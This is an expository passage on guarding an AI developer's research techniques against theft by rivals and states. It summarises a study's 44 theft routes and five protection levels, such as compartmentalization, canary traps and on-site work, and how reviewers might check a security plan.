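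Such a leak can matter more than the theft of one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen model is useful at once, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief builds afterward. Using the technique takes chips, data and skilled engineers, so the danger comes mainly from rival companies and states. Some techniques keep their value for years. Others keep it for only a few weeks, until somebody else discovers them, so they need to stay secret only briefly, like a convoy's route and unlike a set of weights.

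The main defense they recommend is compartmentalization, dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. A reviewer could ask, for each valuable technique, how many people know enough to reproduce it and how many documents, chat channels and code repositories describe it. A developer could make the number of people look smaller than it is by dividing a project on paper while everyone still attends the same weekly meeting.

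Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal such knowledge and propose five levels of protection, which add to the levels for weights. The lowest two are mostly ordinary good practice. The fourth includes "canary traps", false information that the company plants to help trace a leak. The fifth bans remote work on the protected techniques, restricts travel and may require researchers to live on site. It also allows no exceptions to its rules, even when systems are down, which is nearly the opposite of NIST's preference for keeping the mission going.

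The experts disagreed most about measures that would slow research or damage the company's culture. They generally agreed that strong security was needed and would be expensive. A developer may reasonably choose a high level of security for its weights and a lower one for its ideas, but if the plan never mentions the ideas, nobody may have made that choice.
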